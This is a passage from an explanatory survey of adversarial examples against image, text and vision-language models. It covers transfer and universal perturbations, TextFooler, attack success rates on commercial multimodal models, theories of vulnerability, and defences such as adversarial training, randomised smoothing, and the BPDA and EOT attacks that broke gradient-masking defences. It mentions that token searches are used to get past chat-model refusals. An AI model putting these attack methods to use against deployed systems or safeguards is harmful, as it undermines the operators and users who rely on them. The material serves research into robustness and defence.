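The substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's own classifier. Yet MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the FGSM examples made using the substitute. When the attack started from 150 standard test digits instead, the figure was 84.24%. Both attacks used a large perturbation budget, ε = 0.3. Similar attacks caused errors on 96.19% of the altered digits for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google.

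Making a perturbation transfer to another model is harder when it must produce a particular wrong label than when any wrong label will do, because two models may both misclassify an altered image but give it different labels. Attackers therefore often look for perturbations that work on several substitute models at once, since these depend less on the peculiarities of any one model.

### One perturbation for many inputs

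The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small pattern v that changes the model's label for most pictures. They start with v = 0 and go through a set of training pictures. If v doesn't change a picture's label, they find the smallest addition to v that does, add it, and project v back within the size limit. They go through the set repeatedly until v changes the labels of enough pictures in it.

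They used 10,000 training pictures to compute a pattern v for each of six ImageNet networks, letting v change each colour value by up to 10 of its 255 steps. The patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new pictures, depending on the network. With only 500 training pictures, fewer than one for each of the thousand classes, the pattern for GoogLeNet still changed the labels of more than 30% of new pictures. These percentages count all changed labels, including those of pictures that the network had misclassified before the attack.

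The patterns also transferred between networks, and one made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five. An attacker could therefore compute a pattern once, on a model they own, and add it to any number of pictures without querying the target. The networks tended to give the altered pictures one of a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels take up large regions of the space of possible images.

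### Why text needs a different search

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a small step along the gradient nearly always leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any token. The attacker therefore has to replace whole words, and even one replacement can be obvious to a reader or reverse the meaning of a sentence. In a film review, for example, replacing "good" with "bad" can change the correct label as well as the model's prediction.

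Word-substitution attacks replace words with others that should preserve the meaning. TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs only the model's probabilities. It first measures each word's importance by deleting it and checking how far the probability of the correct label falls. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 possible synonyms and removes any that are a different part of speech or that, according to a separate model, change the meaning of the sentence too much. If any remaining candidates change the predicted label, the attack uses the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability the most and moves on to the next word.

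A 20-word sentence with 50 possible replacements for each word has about 10³⁴ versions, which is too many to try, whereas this search needs roughly a thousand queries at most. However, it replaces one word at a time, so it can miss combinations of replacements that cause misclassification only together.

Attacks on a chat model's refusals often use a similar search over tokens, with compliance as the goal instead of a wrong label.

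### Vision-language models in 2026

Vision-language models answer questions about an image in free text, so an attacker has no fixed list of labels to choose from. Many recent attacks instead pick a second image as the target and try to make the model describe the first image as if it were the second. The weights of the leading commercial models are secret, so an attacker has to either query the model or build the perturbation on other models and hope it transfers.

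*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a transfer attack that uses five open models to turn pictures into lists of numbers called features. The attack alters the original picture over 300 small steps so that its features move closer to those of the target, both for the whole picture and for groups of patches. At each step it also tries copies with different brightness and colour balance, so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel values. The limit on the perturbation is 16/255, twice the limit common in classifier experiments.

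They tested the attack in August 2026 on five commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each. Each model described the altered picture and the target picture in at most 25 words. An attempt counted as a success if another model, GPT-4o, gave the two descriptions a similarity score of at least 0.5. The table compares the attack with the better of two earlier attacks.

| Model | Best earlier attack | Jia and colleagues |
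|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

These are high rates for targeted attacks on models whose weights the attacker has never seen. Newer models weren't consistently safer. The same attack succeeded less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Claude Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%). *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked models whether altered pictures and captions matched, and found that small GPT-5 models resisted the alterations better than small GPT-4.1 models.

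Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, partly because researchers choose the threshold for success. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) uses a similarity threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5 in one of its tests. It also shows attacks working through the ordinary browser versions of commercial chat models. In one case, three models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Such examples show that an attack can still work after whatever processing the website applies to an uploaded picture, but they don't show how often.

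Universal perturbations also work against these models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses one pattern to steer arbitrary pictures towards a chosen target. On new pictures, it reports success rates 23.7% higher on GPT-4o and 19.9% higher on Gemini 2.0 than those of the best earlier universal attack.

Attacks succeed far more often on some models than on others. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), which tested open models including Granite-Vision-3.2-2B and Phi-3.5-Vision, a targeted attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on the former at the larger budgets, but only about 2% of the time on the latter at any budget. The paper treats Phi-3.5-Vision as an outlier whose design deserves further study. But a low success rate may reflect a weakness in the attack, as it did with defensive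 distillation.

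## Why do small perturbations change a model's answer?

Researchers don't agree on the explanation. The main hypotheses are that networks behave too much like linear models, that they rely on real patterns people can't see, that in high-dimensional spaces most inputs lie close to an error, and that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. More than one of these may be true.

### Linearity in high dimensions

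Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small perturbations change a deep network's answer because the network behaves largely linearly, not because it is extremely nonlinear, as others had speculated. In a linear model, small changes that match the signs of the weights add up. If each of n input values changes by ε and the weights have average magnitude m, the score moves by εmn, which grows with n.

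Engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, though the networks as a whole are not linear. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The best evidence for the linear explanation is that moving the input one step along the gradient often changes these networks' answers, and that linear classifiers fail in the same way.

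A linear model with high-dimensional inputs can still be robust to small perturbations. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task with 3,072-value pictures that are either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with noise of up to 0.1 on each value. A linear classifier that adds up the values withstands any L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.9. The perturbation's effect on the sum grows with the number of values, but so does the score of the unaltered picture. A linear model is fragile only if its score for the right class is small compared with the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and linearity doesn't explain why this happens in image classifiers.

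Networks built from nearly linear parts can still resist attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger network of the same type on FGSM examples, and its error rate under that attack was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two versions of the noise training. They concluded that deep networks can represent functions that resist attack, but that ordinary training doesn't lead networks to learn them.

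### Features that people cannot see

A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial perturbations exploit such patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is

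- useful if E[y · f(x)] > 0, meaning that it tends to agree with the label;
- robustly useful if E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] > 0, meaning that it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation within the budget.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, so an attacker can reverse what it indicates. To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

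1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a wrong target label for each training picture, and perturb the picture slightly until the classifier gives it that label.
3. Relabel the picture with the target, so that to a person it looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that gave each class its own target. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test pictures.

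| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is more surprising because a network that learned from the visible shapes would score close to zero. If the rule turns cats into deer, for example, every training picture labelled "deer" shows a cat with a faint perturbation towards "deer", so such a network would call real cats "deer". The networks instead learned enough from the perturbations to recognise many real deer.

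This would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on fixed-target pictures made with one ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

They also tried removing the non-robust features by rebuilding each training picture to match the original only in the features that an adversarially trained network uses. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. In Crawford and colleagues' version, this network kept 42.2% accuracy at ε = 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained the same way on the original pictures. At 8/255, however, it scored only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network scored 61.6%, so cleaning the data gives only part of the protection that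 adversarial training does.

### The published replies

In August 2019 the journal Distill published several replies to the paper. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), showed that the perturbations in the random-target pictures also contain faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier that could use only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on those pictures, so part of the 63.3% can be explained without invisible features. Training on the fixed-target pictures gave it only 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% result is much better evidence for invisible features.

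Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations mattered. He stopped training a CIFAR-10 network early, at 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong. He left the pictures unaltered, labelled them with the network's wrong answers, and trained a new network on them, which reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace's explanation is that wrong labels still carry information about the network that produced them. In a more extreme case, he had a digit classifier label pictures of clothes, and a new network trained only on those reached 91.04% on digits.

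Nakkiran's reply offers a way to test Wallace's explanation. He changed PGD so that each step pushes the attacked network towards the target label while keeping ten other networks' answers correct. With ε = 8/255, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on them with their target labels scored 2.5% on ordinary test pictures, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary PGD examples. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, cite this result against Wallace's explanation. It is a good answer, because the labels matched the original network's answers here too, and that was not sufficient for the new network to learn much about real pictures.

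Nakkiran's examples are also adversarial examples that are "just bugs", flaws in one network rather than patterns in the data. Overfitting can cause such flaws. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of the black and white pictures, 10% of them deliberately mislabelled, until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test picture, although the network had been robust after one pass through the data. Engstrom and colleagues accept that bugs exist and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that fixing bugs won't remove the adversarial examples that depend on useful features.

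Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starting weights and measured how far the perturbation changed the copies' average output. They scored this change on a scale where 1 matches the effect of a real picture of the other class, and a score near 0, meaning almost no change, suggests a bug. The share of successful PGD examples scoring below 0.1 was 64.3% at ε = 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. At 8/255, the usual budget, PGD therefore almost always exploits something that independently trained copies share. Bugs may still be common at that budget, since Nakkiran found them easily by looking for them.

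Image transformations also easily disrupt bugs. After Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the target label. Only 3.9% of the examples built not to transfer to other models kept it, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

### How real are the hidden features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can help with one kind of training without being informative in general. They trained networks without labels, for example by having them fill in hidden parts of pictures, and then fitted a simple classifier to what the networks had learned. They compared pictures containing only robust features with pictures containing only non-robust ones. On CIFAR-10, with the least favourable training method, the robust pictures gave 79% of the accuracy from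 ordinary pictures, and the non-robust ones gave 31%. Attacks also transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. This weakens the claim that the features are as real as ears or tails, but not the claim that ordinary classifiers rely on them, which is what an attacker needs.

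The features may also be partly recognisable to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) found recognisable shapes by averaging 2,700 perturbations of each picture, made with 270 networks and ten noisy copies of the picture. Twelve people who saw only the averaged perturbations, inverted and amplified, named the original object with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. The averaged perturbations were partly erasing the object. They cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network cut it to 63.3%.

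### Geometry and the need for data

Because of an effect called concentration of measure, a small set of errors in a high-dimensional space can lie close to almost every input. Suppose each of an input's 150,528 values comes independently from a standard bell curve. A typical input then has an L2 norm of about 388. If a classifier gets 0.1% of these inputs wrong, at least half of all inputs lie within 3.1 of an error, however the errors are arranged. That distance is less than 1% of the typical norm. Raising it to 10 would require an error rate below about one in 10²³.

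This calculation sets no limit for real image classifiers, because photographs do not follow a bell curve and their neighbouring pixels are far from independent. At ε = 8/255, Crawford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 0.7% accuracy, while their adversarially trained one kept 61.6% on the same pictures. The shape of the data therefore can't have made the ordinary network's low accuracy unavoidable.

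Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that when two classes are drawn from separate bell-curve clouds, one training example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that also withstands L∞ perturbations can need a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the input's dimension. This helps explain why a network can do well on ordinary test pictures without being robust. The result doesn't show which patterns the network uses or why a particular perturbation works.

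### The 2026 theorem on convolutional networks

Image classifiers are often convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that such networks are vulnerable even before they have learned anything. Their theorem assumes that

- the weights are random, drawn from bell curves as is standard at the start of training;
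- the number of layers is fixed, and the layers do not get much wider from one to the next;
- the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is smooth and meets some mild conditions on its slope;
- no input value is larger than 1 in size, and the network chooses between two classes by the sign of its output.

Then, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of bounded L2 length changes the network's answer. If an input x has d values and most are not close to zero, this length is of order ‖x‖₂/√d. That is essentially the smallest possible, because even one random linear unit usually needs a perturbation of that order.

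The main idea is easiest to see for an attacker who follows the gradient continuously. Let F(x) be the network's output. With high probability, F(x) is no larger than some constant a, and its gradient has a norm of at least C. The gradient also changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C of x, so it stays at least 2C/3 long throughout that region. An attacker who follows it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least

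(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, so the sign flips. The argument works because the gradient hardly changes nearby, so it is similar to the linear explanation, but rigorous. Non-robust features can't be the cause, because the network hasn't been trained on any data.

The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for it. Its constants depend on the network's design, so it doesn't give the perturbation's size in colour steps for a real picture. The largest gap is that it doesn't cover trained weights. Training can move outputs far from zero or flatten the gradient, and the success of adversarial training shows that the random starting point doesn't determine how robust a network will be.

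### Superposition

A layer with n units can store more than n features if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction fᵢ, its unwanted effect on feature j is aᵢ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩, where ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ measures the overlap. The network learns to filter out these effects when they are small, but an attacker can make them add up. If 50 features each overlap by 0.1 with a target feature, activating each at a strength of 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the target.

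Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks, varying how often features appeared in the data, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, roughly halving the average overlap in the example they examined. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also uses small synthetic models to study the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack.

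The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet18 networks. These autoencoders rewrite a layer's activity as a short list of active features. They reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but they accept that other factors may contribute and that they can't say how much of the effect is due to superposition. Another possible explanation is that a robust network may respond to less detail, leaving less to reconstruct.

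Even in the small networks, vulnerability didn't depend only on the amount of superposition. It dipped when features paired up in exactly opposite directions, although the networks were storing more features than units.

Superposition could fit with Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, as one reason why useful features are so easy to disturb. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network learns from the mislabelled pictures because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another.

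### Are people swayed by the same perturbations?

Perturbations made to fool networks can also affect human judgement, which suggests that they don't contain only patterns people can't perceive. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that when people saw pictures only briefly, the perturbations biased their choices towards the target class and increased their errors. The experiment used a flipped copy of the perturbation as a control, to test whether any added noise would have the same effect. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues also found an effect on people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023).

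How much a perturbation affects people depends heavily on which network produced it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. Small perturbations from ordinary networks hardly changed their answers. With perturbations from adversarially trained networks and a budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. This fits the idea that adversarial training moves networks away from features that people don't use. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) similarly found that CIFAR-10 pictures that fool the best robust networks often fool people.

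Other experiments tested whether people can predict the label a machine will give an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that they reliably can, for pictures including television-like static and collages of features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak and variable. It fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers, and much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial cues such as colour. Many of these images look strange, so the results are weak evidence about invisible perturbations.

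Even robust networks don't classify images the way people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with 60 people who chose between two categories for each picture. The classifiers predicted individual choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, about chance, while the other participants' majority choice predicted them 85.0–86.8% of the time. On pictures designed to make other models disagree, the classifiers did better than chance but worse than the human majority. Removing easily disturbed features evidently still leaves some that people don't use.

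### Would the same causes make cost easy to change?

These explanations concern wrong answers, and their proponents did not test whether they also apply to attacks on running cost. What follows is therefore inference, except for one measurement by Gorton and Lewis.

The linearity explanation most clearly predicts that small perturbations can also increase a model's computation. Multi-exit networks and patch-dropping transformers use scores to decide how much to compute. If such a score responds almost linearly to the input, many small changes should together push it across the threshold for more computation, just as they push a class score across a decision boundary. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem suggests the same for a random network whose output decides whether to continue, provided the threshold is close to the usual output.

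Concentration of measure would apply to any common enough set of inputs, including those that need a lot of computation. In the bell-curve example, if 1% of inputs made a network run all its layers, at least half of all inputs would lie within a distance of 2.3 of one that did. The argument would give no reason to expect inputs that need far more computation than any ordinary input does.

Non-robust features explain less about attacks on running cost, because Ilyas and colleagues define these features by their correlation with the label. An attacker could use them to lower a network's confidence and so delay an early exit, but they don't specifically explain why a small change would reduce the number of zero activations in a network or make a text generator write a longer answer.

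Superposition might predict that adversarial examples cause more activity inside the network, since the attacker has to activate many interfering features at once. Gorton and Lewis found this for PGD examples, which activated about 351 autoencoder features on average in the last stage of ResNet18, compared with about 126 for ordinary pictures. FGSM examples activated only about 128. However, the autoencoder's features are not the network's own units, and Gorton and Lewis did not measure energy or time. To test the prediction, researchers would have to run the same attacks on hardware that skips zeros and count the network's own nonzero values.

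## How well can a model be defended against misclassification?

Known defences stop many small perturbations but not all. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 0% after an attack with ε = 8/255. The best-defended networks still classify about 75% correctly at the same ε, mainly because of adversarial training. Many other defences only made adversarial examples harder to find, and failed once someone designed an attack specifically against them.

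### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training instead tries to make the loss small on the worst version of each picture that the budget allows:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the training pictures and their labels, and L depends on θ because the network computes it. The inner maximum is the accuracy attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with PGD:

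1. Take a small batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Attack each picture with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, keeping their correct labels.
4. Change the weights to lower that loss, then repeat with the next batch.

The attack starts afresh at every round because the weights have changed, and old adversarial examples may no longer work.

This procedure only corrects errors that PGD can find. Training with a single gradient step takes less computation, but the network can learn to withstand that one step while several smaller steps still fool it, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network reached 50.45% robust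 accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. A multi-step method did better but took several times as much computation.

### What adversarial training costs

Training against the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per step, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Robust networks also need much more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers add pictures from image generators. The paper's best network trained on 300 million generated pictures, and its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

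Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, known as clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. At the usual L∞ budgets, the defended models' clean accuracy averaged 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when Bunzel counted only exact matches of design. The 7.6-point loss on CIFAR-10 raises the error rate from about 5% to more than 12%.

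Engineers can partly choose how to balance clean accuracy against robust accuracy. TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty, weighted by a number β, for any change the attack causes in the network's probabilities. A higher β usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, but not always. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

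The most serious limitation of adversarial training is that the designer has to know in advance which changes an attacker will make. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) calls this a more fundamental drawback than the computing cost. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a large ImageNet network trained against L∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 71.0% against those attacks and 70.4% against L2 attacks, but only 46.7% against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. The three figures aren't strictly comparable because each type of attack has its own budget.

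Attackers can also rotate a picture, compress it or change its colours. In 2023, Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. According to *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick whichever attack worked best.

### The best results so far

Most of the figures below come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled in 2020. Two are versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and one relies only on querying the model. A picture counts as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. When Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models this way, nearly all scored lower than their designers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

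| Dataset and L∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on RobustBench in July 2026 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
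| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues' network, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The two models that lead RobustBench in 2026 date from 2024 and use MeanSparse, a method that removes small variations from the internal values of an already trained network. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, slightly better than Wang and colleagues' result if the budget is the same.

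Defenses have improved greatly, but an attacker can still change the answer on about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the leading network would otherwise get right. Larger networks and more data probably won't eliminate this weakness. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* predicts from many training runs that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level with present methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

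A score of 100% may not be a sensible goal. In a small test described in the same paper, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original label. At 32 by 32 pixels, a budget of 8/255 is evidently enough to change what some pictures show, although experimenters usually assume it isn't.

The current scores may also be too high. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the huge synthetic training sets contain pictures very similar to the test pictures, and that training on just the most similar 1% could give about as much robustness as training on the whole set. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, one of the smaller networks scored 56.85% against PGD when it trained only on real pictures, and 73.77% when 90% of the training pictures were synthetic. Some of that gain may come from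 near-copies of the test pictures, in which case the network would do less well on new ones.

### Randomised smoothing

A stronger attack could lower any of the scores in the table. Randomised smoothing instead provides a proof that no perturbation below a certain length can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019.

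The method makes many copies of the input and adds random noise to every value of each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label wins. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. If p is more than one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. R is called the certified radius. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. For example, if σ = 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies receive the winning label, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and R ≈ 0.64. The formula cautiously assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival label.

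The proof works because a perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the classifier has to give many of the same answers. In the worst case, the winning label's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce the share from 90% to about 75%, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

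Nobody knows p exactly, so the defender estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower value. Even if 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that gives a certified radius of about 1.23, but computing it takes 1,000 runs of the classifier.

These radii are small for large pictures. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture, an L2 perturbation of length 0.64 changes each value by less than half a colour step, whereas an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight steps. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but makes the copies harder to classify. In 2023 Carlini and co-authors reduced this problem by using a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to clean each copy before classifying it. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer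 stays the same, not whether it is correct.

### Cleaning or rejecting the input

Input purification tries to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. Simple versions crop the picture, compress it as a JPEG or round its colour values. Others use a model trained on ordinary pictures. PixelDefend searches near the input for a picture to which its model assigns a higher probability. Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest picture that its image generator can produce. Diffusion purification adds noise and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation.

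A detector flags inputs that look unusual but doesn't change them. One detector from 2018 measured how far each input lay from its neighbours in the data. Like defences that alter the input, detectors can protect an existing classifier without retraining it. However, an attacker who knows about the added step can try to fool the whole system. Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods this way in 2017.

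### Defences that masked the gradient

Gradient masking happens when a defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation worked this way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They bypassed six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

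Some of the defences included a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues overcame this with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defence first cleans the picture with a function g and then classifies the result with f. The attacker runs both steps normally, but calculates the gradient as if g had left the picture unchanged:

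∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

This is reasonable because a cleaning step should change an ordinary picture very little. If g changes the picture more, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of g when calculating the gradient. The gradient is then slightly wrong at every step, so the attack may need more steps, but it usually still succeeds.

Other defences were random. One resized each picture to a random size and added a random border, which gave about 12,500 possible combinations. A perturbation that works for one combination may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore looks for a perturbation that works on average. If t is a random transformation, the attacker follows

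∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x))

which is the average gradient over k random draws. Athalye and co-workers had used the same idea to design the 3D-printed turtle that passed for a rifle. Against one defence that randomly switched off parts of the network, ten draws per step were enough. The designers of the resizing defence had called an attack on all its combinations computationally impossible, but EOT reduced its accuracy to zero.

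PixelDefend and Defense-GAN run long chains of calculations, which can make gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. BPDA skips the chain when calculating the gradient. The table shows what happened to four of the defences.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy reported by its designers | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
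| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding pictures from clean patches and similar changes | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. It was meant to stop the network from behaving linearly, but its main effect was to remove the gradient. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy under the same limit on perturbation size, so adding the encoding made the network easier to fool. The network had been trained against a weak attack and hadn't learned to withstand a strong one.

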